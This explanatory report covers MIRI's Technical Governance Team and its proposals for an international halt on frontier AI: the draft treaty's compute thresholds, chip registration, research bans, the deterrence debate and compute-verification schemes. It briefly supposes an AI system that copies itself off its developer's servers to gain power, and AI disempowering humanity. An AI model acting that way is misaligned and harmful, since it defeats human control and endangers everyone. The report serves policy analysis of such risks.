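# MIRI's Technical Governance Team and its proposals for an international halt to frontier AI

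## The team and its argument for an AI off switch

The Technical Governance Team is a small research group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Since 2024 it has studied how governments could halt the development of the most advanced AI systems, what rules a halt would need, and how countries could check each other's compliance. In the team's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) explain why they want a halt. They expect companies to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, before anyone knows how to control it, and they think human extinction is the likely result.

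### From alignment research to policy

MIRI began with nearly the opposite aim. According to its chief executive, Bourgon (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky soon decided that this was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment, the problem of making sure an AI system has the goals its developers intend. It later spent years on mathematical theories of agency and then, from 2017, on a more engineering-heavy programme. In December 2020 Nate Soares, a senior figure at MIRI, judged that this programme had "largely failed".

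MIRI turned to policy in 2023 and announced the change in January 2024. According to Bourgon, it did so because the staff had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than they expected. Yudkowsky's article in TIME, which called for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the magazine's most-read page for a week. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a US Senate forum by asking attendees, including Bourgon, how likely they thought a doomsday was. MIRI's first objective became an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Bourgon wrote that such efforts "seem very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan he knew of looked worse.

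In a footnote to the same update, one dissenter at MIRI argued that the organization's advantage lay in research, and that it should produce technical work to support regulators and persuade government science advisers. The new team's work fits that description fairly closely, though it supports a much more drastic policy.

Lisa Thiergart founded the team in February 2024, according to MIRI. *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024) listed only her and Peter Barnett as members and gave a target of five to eight people by the end of the year. At first the team planned to study the weaknesses of AI companies' voluntary safety policies, answer governments' requests for comment and advise policymakers. The first five items on MIRI's *Research* page are comments to US agencies or senators. Thiergart no longer leads the team. Its main authors since have been Barnett, who has a physics degree and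 came to MIRI in 2022 to work on alignment; Aaron Scher, who joined in July 2024 and concentrates on verification; and David Abecassis, a former video game designer who had studied US-China competition. Brian Abeyta was also an author of the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published in November 2025. In December 2025 MIRI announced a research fellowship for 2026, and the fellows have studied questions such as how secure areas inside chips could help inspectors.

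### Why chips are the usual point of control

Most of the team's proposals depend on a few facts about how companies make AI. Training sets or changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Both consist of enormous amounts of arithmetic, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). The total for a training run is the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the seconds they run. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days at full speed.

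Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips to train, while a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. A government therefore has to watch a few very large buildings to prevent a dangerous model from being trained, but it may have to watch many small ones to stop people from using a model that already exists.

Chips suit this purpose because frontier training needs large numbers of them, few factories can make them, and so many physical objects are hard to hide and easy to count. Models and training methods are information, so anyone who has them can copy them. Barnett and Scher do not assume that controlling chips will always work. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, steadily reduces the number of chips a developer needs to reach a given capability. Countries may also build their own chip industries, and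 developers may learn to spread training over many small sites.

### The option first, the halt later

The agenda distinguishes a Halt from an Off Switch. A Halt is a global, enforced moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI, possibly lasting decades. An Off Switch is the technical, legal and institutional means to carry out a Halt if governments decide on one. Barnett and Scher want both, but in 2025 they mainly asked for the Off Switch.

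The reason is partly political. The team acknowledges that no consensus for a Halt exists, and an Off Switch does not require one. An official who thinks talk of extinction is overblown may still want to know where the chips are, or to be able to shut down a project that is helping terrorists design a pathogen. The other reason is that chip registries, inspection rights and a chain of command take time to set up, so governments cannot wait until they need them. The Off Switch could also have levels, so that a government could respond to misuse by criminals without using the measures meant for a rogue AI.

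Barnett and Scher divide the work into three capacities. The first is acute risk mitigation, the ability to handle an emergency such as an AI system that has copied itself off its developer's servers and is trying to gain power. This would require early warning systems, a clear chain of command and more than one independent way to shut off a data center. Such an emergency might also be the "warning shot" that makes a longer halt politically possible, if humanity survives it and governments do more than fix the specific fault. If governments act before any emergency, they can skip this stage.

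The next step is a short-term pause of months to a few years, to allow time to build something more durable. The United States might pause alone if its companies were far enough ahead, then use the lead to negotiate. Because a pause at home would require a sacrifice, it would be a believable sign that the country took the danger seriously. If its lead were small or nonexistent, the United States would have to pause at the same time as China. The agenda leaves the order of events open.

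The agenda says the long-term moratorium could last years, decades or "centuries". It would end when researchers had justified confidence that advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe, and Barnett and Scher say the field lacks even a theoretical roadmap for getting there. Work on narrow systems for medicine or biology could continue in the meantime, possibly alongside a single international project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Algorithmic progress would do the most harm at this stage, because it would make the same stock of chips more dangerous each year and shorten breakout time, the time a party that abandoned the agreement would need to build ASI. Governments could respond by restricting research or dismantling part of the chip supply chain. The agreement would also have to survive elections better than the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did.

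### Four scenarios and how the agenda rates them

Barnett and Scher compare the Off Switch and Halt with three other courses. In the US National Project, the American government takes control of domestic AI development, denies chips and models to its rivals, and uses AI to automate AI research until it has ASI and can dictate terms to everyone else. Barnett and Scher take this idea from the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner and from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Light-Touch is roughly the present arrangement, in which private companies run AI development with little government intervention. In Threat of Sabotage, great powers keep one another's AI weak by threatening to wreck any project that goes too far.

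| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Loss of control here means that AI disempowers humanity, and lock-in means that bad values or a bad regime, such as a global dictatorship, become permanent. The ratings are the authors' own judgements, based mainly on the general description of each scenario, and don't include probabilities. The outcomes in the columns also differ in severity, since the world could recover from many wars and misuses of AI but not from extinction.

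An appendix to the agenda lists the premises behind these judgements, which depend most on the one about alignment. Barnett and Scher assume that alignment is a hard technical problem that may take decades to solve, and that capabilities will go from roughly human to superhuman in under ten years. On these assumptions, it hardly matters who wins a race to ASI, because the winner's system will probably be misaligned. Someone who thinks alignment is fairly tractable would lower the "High" rating for loss of control under the National Project and Light-Touch, which would remove much of the Halt's advantage. Some would remain, because a rushed project can fail even at an easy problem, and because the National Project's ratings for war and lock-in are based on what rivals would do to stop it and what the winner might do afterwards.

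The first row also seems to assume that the Halt works. The agenda lists "difficult to implement" among the Halt's drawbacks, but its four ratings do not appear to include the chance that it breaks down, whereas the National Project's ratings clearly include the ways that project could go wrong. The appendix names political and technical feasibility as the most important assumptions, so a reader who doubts them has reason to raise the ratings in the first row.

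The agenda acknowledges advantages in both of the rivals that allow development to continue. A single national project could impose safeguards on everyone working at the frontier and keep dangerous models from terrorists. Light-Touch delivers economic benefits soonest, alarms China least and may spread power among more actors. Its more optimistic supporters would also invest heavily in defensive technology, so that dangerous AI could spread without doing much damage. Barnett and Scher doubt this would work because some weapons, especially biological ones, look much easier to build than to defend against.

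The "Mid" rating for lock-in under a Halt reflects a real risk, since would-be autocrats would want control of an authority able to shut down AI everywhere. The team proposes to address this with a multilateral treaty that binds all parties equally. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the same worry about concentrated power, along with the danger of ceding ground to authoritarian states. The essay still concludes that people should try hard to gain the ability to restrain AI, which supports the Off Switch but falls well short of supporting a Halt lasting decades.

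### The case for deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe the most developed alternative to a negotiated Halt in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In Delaney's restatement of the argument (*Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*), great powers will fear for their survival if a rival is about to build ASI alone, so they will stop the rival by force, with cyberattacks on its data centers or strikes on its chips and power supply. If each side knows this, neither has much reason to race.

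MAIM is attractive largely because it requires so little of states. Unlike a treaty, which needs trust or at least inspectors, deterrence needs only that Washington and Beijing each refuse to be dominated, which they already do. Neither has to accept any theory about misaligned AI. MAIM also benefits from the fact that frontier training takes place in large, visible and fragile facilities. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answered critics by arguing that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage, so the useful task is to find measures that stabilise the standoff.

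The team had published a reply, *Refining MAIM*, in April 2025, which MIRI presents as one author's view and not the whole institute's. *Refining MAIM* takes seven conditions from the literature on deterrence. A state must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing a red line, and its rival must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. The rival needs both the means and the will to respond. The penalty it threatens must outweigh the gain from the action, and the threatened state must be responsive to losses and gains.

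MAIM's biggest problem is the red line. Hendrycks has suggested drawing it at a fleet of AIs doing fully automated AI research, which he expects to take months and to be visible from outside. The reply's author thinks this is about the latest point at which anyone could react. Companies approach that point gradually, with each new model speeding up research a little more, so a rival may never be able to identify the day the line is crossed. Developers cannot reliably predict what their own next model will do, and a foreign intelligence service knows less than they do. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that the threat of attack would win inspection rights, but a state needs some information about its rivals' projects before it can make the threat credibly.

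Sabotage may also achieve too little. A developer whose training run is corrupted can go back to an earlier saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably hit only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games the author had seen, the two sides sabotaged each other constantly and both kept advancing, though the author admits that the sample is small. A delay would do little to deter a government that believes it could gain permanent supremacy. To deter it, the rival would have to threaten things unrelated to AI, which would increase the risk of a wider war.

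The criticism of the red line is persuasive. The evidence on sabotage is thinner, since a few war games reveal little about what sustained strikes on power plants and chip factories would do. The reply's conclusion is closer to MAIM than its tone suggests. The author wants to keep deterrence but move the red line to an earlier stage, either the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, which outsiders can observe. A Halt would need threats too, because a treaty has to deal with those who break it, and Yudkowsky had already written in TIME that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data center. Barnett and Scher likewise see that if rival powers made a sabotage regime stable by opening their facilities and reducing their stocks of chips, they would end up with something much like an Off Switch.

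### What an Off Switch would consist of

The agenda left the design of the Off Switch as an open question. Two months later Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, drew up an inventory of 35 measures in six groups:

- chip location: tracking shipments, gathering chips in declared data centers and inspecting those centers
- chip manufacturing: watching for new factories, controlling their equipment and, if necessary, shutting them down
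- compute monitoring: setting thresholds and checking or limiting what chips are doing
- other monitoring: mandatory reports, outside evaluations, auditors, whistleblowers and espionage
- limiting proliferation: securing models and training secrets, and restricting open release
- research: keeping track of key researchers and banning some lines of work

They also graded each measure for technological readiness. Fifteen received "High", meaning that no technical hurdle stands in the way, twelve "Medium", and eight "Low", meaning that no working prototype existed in mid-2025. Tracking shipments, inspecting buildings and closing factories were all graded "High". The measures graded "Low" include chips that report their own location, hardware that enforces rules on its own use, and models that nobody can retrain for harmful purposes. Governments could therefore have built a crude Off Switch,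 one that finds the chips and cuts the power, with 2025 technology. They lacked the means to stop dangerous work while letting harmless work continue, and it would be much harder to win support for a Halt that destroys the everyday usefulness of AI.

Barnett and colleagues compared the inventory with five plans for restraining AI, including MAIM. All five require substantial control over chips. The most austere is a moratorium on making new chips. Chip factories are few, expensive and fragile, and rivals can easily see whether one is running, so this plan avoids most verification problems. But it becomes less effective with each year that chip production continues, and the paper cites a forecast that AI computing capacity will increase tenfold within two years.

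### How governments could lose the option

*The Closing Window*, which Barnett presented at a workshop in 2026, is about that decay. Barnett describes fifteen pathways that could make restraint much harder or impossible for governments, and sorts them by whether the damage is reversible. The pathways also fall into four groups: governments lose track of the hardware, limits on training stop working, someone creates a catastrophically dangerous model, or restraint becomes politically infeasible.

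The political pathways are the easiest to reverse. Barnett counts corporate lobbying, refusal of inspections and weak enforcement as reversible, though dependence on AI and a more divided world would be difficult to undo. Hardware that has spread through smuggling and ordinary sales would be difficult to recover. Five pathways, all concerning knowledge or software, are almost impossible to reverse. Two of these are algorithmic progress and the arrival of new, far more efficient methods. Estimates of the yearly fall in the computation needed for a given capability range from threefold to sixtyfold. If a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a dangerous model, it would no longer be possible to control AI through chips.

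The other three are the creation of a dangerous model, its release, and the release of one that can survive without human help. Creation alone does lasting damage, even if the developer keeps the model secure. The parameters of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk, and normal training leaves copies on many machines. A government could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to a rival. Once such a model exists, a Halt would have to cover inference as well as training, down to clusters of a few chips.

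Barnett defines "catastrophically dangerous" broadly to cover models that could cause a catastrophe directly, models that could substantially help to build such a model, and models that someone could modify to do either. His regime would let people keep using existing AI, on the grounds that it does not meet this definition. That premise is the most likely to stop being true, since companies are openly trying to automate AI research. Once one of them succeeds, a less disruptive Halt, in which the public gives up only future systems, will no longer be possible.

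Barnett admits that there are no clear points of no return, and concludes that governments should act early by registering existing chips, keeping the supply chain narrow, funding monitoring technology, requiring companies to report what their models can do, and starting talks with China. One could make the same argument in any year, so it is more persuasive the less burdensome the measures are. Barnett considers the burden relatively small. That is easy to accept for reporting rules and diplomacy, but harder for his suggestions that governments limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and that new chips be designed to work only if their location can be verified.

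## What the draft agreement would ban and how it would be enforced

The 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets out a Halt in fifteen articles, with notes on each article's reasons and precedents, the latter mostly from arms control. Every member would promise not to build ASI, which the draft defines for legal purposes as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test a system for that ability, so the working rules cover things inspectors can count or observe. Anyone who trains a model above the limits without permission is assumed to be trying to build ASI. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses that negotiators would need to study and revise.

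### Limits on training

The draft agreement would ban training that uses more than 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold. Anyone could train freely below 10^22 FLOP, the Monitored Threshold. Between the two, a developer would need permission. It would have to disclose its code, its data and an estimate of the FLOP it planned to use. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing at the site, and they would check that the code used only methods on an approved list, the whitelist. An international technical body could examine the model during training and order a pause if its abilities looked worrying. The same body could exempt work in areas such as self-driving cars or medicine, even above the Strict Threshold.

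The draft agreement would set a separate rule for existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and had released many of them for anyone to download, so governments could not recall those. The agreement would let people keep using these models but would ban giving them more than 10^23 FLOP of further training, known as post-training.

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and a run at the Strict Threshold would cost around a million dollars. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that the team would prefer to limit capabilities directly. But developers can calculate a run's FLOP in advance, while they learn what a model can do only after training it, which may be too late. Nobody knows how much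 computation ASI would take. The team admits it is betting that 10^24 FLOP would not be enough to build ASI with the methods and data available when the agreement began. It left a margin partly because it expected one or two years of further progress before then.

### Why sixteen chips

The draft applies to any "covered chip cluster", a set of AI chips with more computing capacity than sixteen of NVIDIA's H100 chips. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and make a cluster about the size of a well-funded university lab's. Within 120 days of the agreement's start, each member would have to find all such clusters on its territory, move them into declared facilities and register the chips. Large data centers could stay where they were and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger building and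 use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors would monitor what the chips were doing, and owners would have to switch off any chips the inspectors could not check.

The number sixteen comes from the training limits. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second at 8-bit precision, a compact number format that speeds up training. At 50% utilisation, sixteen of them perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in about two years.

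The training limit caps the total arithmetic and the chip limit caps its speed, so together they determine how long an illegal run would take. Someone with sixteen undeclared chips could pass the Monitored Threshold in a week, probably unnoticed. To pass the Strict Threshold, they would have to run the chips for two years, which would be unprecedented and might attract attention.

The chip limit gives much less protection against someone who downloads a powerful old model and improves it, because by the same arithmetic, sixteen chips would reach the 10^23 limit on post-training in 73 days. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters as small as sixteen chips.

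The technical body would track each new chip from the factory until it is installed in a declared cluster, and factories it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues are stricter about equipment because a country could join, build up a chip industry and then leave. Sales to countries outside the agreement would normally be refused. The United States and China could also cap yearly production to prevent stockpiling.

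### Why the draft bans research

Because algorithmic progress would weaken these limits, the draft would also restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across unmonitored sites, and on the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The technical body would sort this work into "Controlled" research, which it would monitor, and "Banned" research, which nobody could conduct, fund, teach or publish. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

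The Strict Threshold (10^24 FLOP) is 100 times the Monitored Threshold (10^22 FLOP). Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after about 4.2 years, a run of 10^22 FLOP would match what initially took 10^24 FLOP, and sixteen chips could do in a week what had once taken them two years. If the computation needed fell sixtyfold each year, this would take about 1.1 years. These figures are only illustrative, since they assume that progress continues at a constant rate, which the research ban is meant to prevent.

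The sixtyfold figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which the team published in December 2025, and it measures something different from the threefold estimate. The threefold estimate uses data from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training, the long first stage of training. The newer analysis uses data from 2023 to 2025 and measures how quickly the least computation that any model needed to reach a given benchmark score fell. It therefore includes gains from post-training and from distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's outputs. This catch-up rate is the relevant figure for how soon someone with few chips could reproduce an existing model, but it is a poorer guide to how soon anyone could surpass existing models, which is the agreement's main concern.

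Sixty is also the high end of the analysis's headline range. It is a weighted average across capability levels. The median is 16, which would close the gap in about 1.7 years. The author's best guess is 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. A commenter objected that two models trained with unusually large amounts of computation, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, were driving the result. When the author removed them, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, all such estimates rest on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions, and most of the gains may come from better data. If so, a ban on new algorithms alone would miss much of the progress, though the draft's definition of AI methods also includes ways of selecting and generating data.

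Average rates also hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at once. An entirely different approach to AI might need few specialised chips.

The chip limits would do little to slow research by themselves. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much computation went into the experiments behind each. The original transformer experiments took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations required negligible computation. A cap equal to the computation used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would still have allowed about half of the innovations. So would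 a cap of eight H100s, half the number the draft leaves unmonitored.

Barnett counted only published experiments, so the total computation used, including on failures, was higher, but researchers short of chips would probably use them more carefully. The study also leaves out post-training and the methods that closed companies keep secret. Among innovations that used a significant amount of computation, the amount was growing about 2.5-fold a year, so caps might do more to slow research later. The study supports the case for a legal ban but suggests that the ban would be hard to enforce, because much of the forbidden work needs little equipment.

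### Letting existing models run

The draft restricts training much more than inference. This preserves most of AI's everyday usefulness, and inspectors can more easily tell whether someone is creating a new model than whether an existing one is doing something dangerous. But the approach relies on the assumption, stated in the notes to Article VII, that as of August 2025 existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to advance the creation of ASI substantially just by running.

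That assumption no longer holds. By November 2025 MIRI had cited anecdotal evidence that AI had begun to speed up AI development significantly inside companies. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the leading companies' code and doing a growing share of their research. A model running legally in a declared data center could now do some of the research that the treaty forbids humans to do. Barnett warned of this change in *The Closing Window*. Governments adopting the draft now would probably have to add rules on inference or stop people from using the newest models.

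Inference could also weaken the training limits. A "reasoning" model gives better answers when it spends more computation on each one. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that this could derail governance based on training thresholds. A developer might train a model below the threshold and make up the difference by running it for longer, a loophole that *The Inference Gap* also identifies in the EU's AI Act. Or the developer might have the model work at length on hard problems, train a successor on the answers, and repeat the process.

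Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tested these ideas against public benchmark results during a fellowship with the team. The results are fairly reassuring on the first idea. Scores levelled off as models used more inference, and models trained with more computation did better at any given inference budget. Offsetting a tenfold cut in training computation took about 25 times more inference, although the token counts in the post's main example imply a factor of about 14. The data were sparse and did not cover running a model many times and keeping the best answer.

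The self-training loop is harder to dismiss. Ruiloba Portilla could not observe it directly, but found that the cost of running a standard set of benchmarks was falling by a median factor of 73 a year, which makes generating training data much cheaper. The draft counts repeated self-play as training, but it does not clearly count the computation one model uses to generate data for another, a gap negotiators would need to close.

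### Two governments with vetoes

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. It would act by consensus and could admit other members. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would track chips, classify research and test new models. The body's director-general could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Either Council member could veto the body's decisions.

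Scher and colleagues chose this structure because no agreement could work without both countries, and a small council can act quickly. Other members could recommend amendments but not vote on them. The veto also protects the two countries most able to build ASI, since surprise inspections would need the Council's consensus and either government could refuse one on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, whose independent checks the draft explicitly supports.

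### Sanctions, force and withdrawal

A member suspected of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI facilities.

Any member could take such action, against members or non-members, if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build ASI. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try milder measures such as sanctions and visa bans. It would also have to state publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop, and it could not use the ASI threat as an excuse to take territory or change a regime. Other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iran's nuclear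 sites in June 2025 as a precedent, and argue that explicit rules make the threat of attack clearer and harder to abuse.

The rules would restrain small countries more than large ones. The Council would review each attack, but since it acts by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. A nuclear-armed country outside the agreement would not have promised to refrain from retaliating. Attacking such a country would carry much the same risk of escalation as under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, though inspections should make attacks based on false alarms less likely.

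A member could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but would have to surrender or disable its covered clusters and chipmaking equipment during that time. It would remain open to attack afterwards. A government leaving to build ASI would have little reason to cooperate, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They suggest stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

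### Getting there in stages

Scher and colleagues describe a hypothetical path by which governments would adopt these measures in stages. The United States and China begin by promising not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, and by tracking chips at home. They then open secure lines of communication, exchange confidential reports on their most powerful systems and warn each other of large training runs. Next they negotiate limits and test ways to check them before the full agreement takes effect. During the Halt, researchers would work on alignment and governments on problems such as unemployment and concentrated power. The last stage is the safe development of ASI, after the alignment field has had a record of success over several years.

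Arms control has often developed gradually like this, and the early steps would be useful even if the later ones never came. But the draft depends on a halt before anyone trains a dangerous model, and a gradual approach gives companies more time to train one.

### Objections to the design

Some countries may refuse to join. Scher and colleagues think that a US-China agreement without global enforcement might hold for only a couple of years before another country caught up. They propose making membership the only legal way to buy AI chips, and using sanctions and ultimately force against countries that pursue ASI anyway. This should work as long as ASI requires a great many chips. It would do less to stop research. Barnett concluded that existing export controls were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

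An authoritarian government could also use the powers to monitor data centers and track researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a company that built an aligned ASI might leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. They propose narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control as safeguards. This reply is strong for readers who expect ASI soon, but others would be accepting real surveillance to prevent a concentration of power they consider unlikely.

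A shorter pause would have smaller downsides, and the team accepts that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. It wants an agreement that can last for decades because nobody knows how long alignment will take, and because leaders could always end a long Halt early. Ending it early may be difficult, however, since the agreement has no expiry date and both Council members would have to consent to relaxing it.

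Many researchers hope to shorten the wait by having AI do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues doubt that the first human-level systems could solve alignment quickly, and more capable systems would be more dangerous to build. The systems doing the work would also have to be already trustworthy or safely controllable. These are good reasons not to rely on the plan. But alignment researchers also learn from experiments on capable models, and a Halt would prevent them from studying more capable ones. The draft allows exemptions for safety evaluations but does not set up a larger programme for such experiments.

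Others think the draft is too permissive and that governments should destroy the chips. If governments also dismantled the chip factories, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild the means to develop ASI, which would give others plenty of time to respond. Scher and colleagues decided against destruction because they thought inspectors could track chips and check their use, and because people would lose the benefits of existing AI. Their decision was easier to defend when running an existing model seemed harmless. The case for at least switching off chips whose use inspectors cannot check, which the draft already requires, gets stronger as existing models can do more AI research.

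## How inspectors could check that training and research have stopped

Neither the United States nor China would take the other's word that it had stopped, so the draft agreement depends on verification, which is meant to give each party confidence that the others are following the rules. Inspectors would have to find the chips, check what they are being used for and look for forbidden research, some of which needs very few chips. Large data centers would be by far the easiest part to check.

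### Finding the chips

An H100 chip draws about 700 watts. A hundred thousand of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, which requires substations and transmission lines that satellites can photograph. Satellites can also detect the waste heat. A government could bury the lines, but Scher and colleagues point out that the digging would take a long time and would be visible. They suggest sending inspectors to every site with unusually high power use, including aluminium smelters, in case someone has converted one into a secret data center.

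Sixteen H100s need only about 11 kilowatts, so satellites can't help find clusters near the draft's size limit. Investigators would have to rely on mandatory reports, sales records from chip and server companies, interviews with the technicians who build and cool data centers, undercover purchases and tips from whistleblowers. Governments could also pay owners to hand over chips. Sales records are useful even for finding classified projects, which probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. They are less useful for tracing smuggled chips, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

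The team's estimates of difficulty depend heavily on size:

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | How hard it is to find | Time to reach the Strict Threshold | Target date for registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | About 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | Probably easy | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | Quite difficult below this size | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | Challenging | 2 years | Year 2 |

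Most AI chips are in relatively few large facilities, so inspectors could cover the majority of them within days. Small clusters would take far longer. The main text of the draft gives members 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, but the timetable in its appendix allows two years for the smallest. Mid-sized clusters are more worrying, because nobody is sure that inspectors could find a cluster of 1,000 chips, and one could pass the Strict Threshold (10^24 FLOP) in under two weeks. One such run would probably not produce ASI, if the team has set the threshold correctly, but it would leave little time to react.

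### What the known chips are doing

The team's work on this question began with *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Scher and Thiergart used three goals as examples: tracking where AI chips are, confirming that tracked chips are not doing large-scale training, and certifying the results of tests on models. They found that many of the ideal tools did not exist yet, but that physical access could often substitute for them. An inspector in a data center can confirm that the chips are off without new technology, but verification becomes hard when the owner wants to keep using them.

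One fairly simple approach, known as interconnect limits, is to limit the connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training required chips to exchange data much faster than inference did, so chips joined only by slow cables could run existing models but not train large new ones. Inspectors can check cables more easily than programs. But the approach works only while training needs fast connections, and researchers keep reducing that need. MIRI published a project on this method in July 2026.

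Another option is a trusted execution environment, a protected area inside a chip that even the chip's owner should not be able to read or alter. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND working paper, describes how similar security features could let a cluster's own software check the owner's declarations of which jobs are training and which are inference. NVIDIA's H100 already has such an environment, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that using the technology for governance still requires research and development. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for on-chip controls that could withstand a capable state trying to cheat undetected. Fitting them to existing chips might take another year or two.

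### Recording the work and re-running samples

Naci Cankaya, a researcher on the team, doubts that rival governments would ever trust the same chip. In June 2026 Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposed a system that avoids the need for one. It would work as follows:

1. The owner divides the chips into groups of perhaps a few hundred. Data can enter or leave each group only through monitored cables.
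2. A device on each cable, called a network tap, copies the traffic, such as users' requests and the model's answers. It converts the data into hashes, short codes that would change if the data changed but do not reveal it, and sends only the hashes to the foreign inspectors.
3. The owner keeps the data, with a log of the model, hardware and software that produced it.
4. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random. The owner must feed the matching data into a small group of isolated computers inside the same facility.
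5. At least three separate systems there repeat the computation and compare the result with the record. The owner trusts one of them, the inspectors another and a third party the last. They also check whether the work was inference or training, whether the model was on an approved list and whether the use was allowed.
6. If the systems agree, they release a minimal result, such as the list of hashes they checked.

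The owner's data never leaves the facility, even in encrypted form. The owner receives a copy of everything the inspectors' devices send out and can recompute the hashes to check that they contain nothing else. Before a signal leaves, the owner's equipment converts it from light to electricity and back, which removes any message hidden in its timing or in the light itself.

Re-running a large model takes powerful chips that the inspectors may not trust. Cankaya would give those chips the inputs but withhold the recorded output, so that a compromised chip could not copy it. A much simpler device, which the inspectors can trust, would then compare the chips' output with the recorded one.

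In Cankaya's system the two sides would jointly inspect only parts without computing logic, such as optical splitters and enclosures, because sabotage is so hard to rule out in more complex electronics. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by altering only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rival countries could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

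Inspectors would need to re-run very little of the recorded work. If a fraction p of the records is false and inspectors check n of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Three thousand checks give a 95% chance of catching an owner who falsifies one record in a thousand, however many records there are. But in a fleet of 200,000 chips, a thousandth of the work is the output of 200 chips. To have the same chance of catching an owner who hides the work of just 16 chips, inspectors would need about 37,000 checks, assuming that records are spread evenly across the fleet. That is still a tiny sample of the roughly 17 billion requests that Cankaya estimates such a fleet would handle each day.

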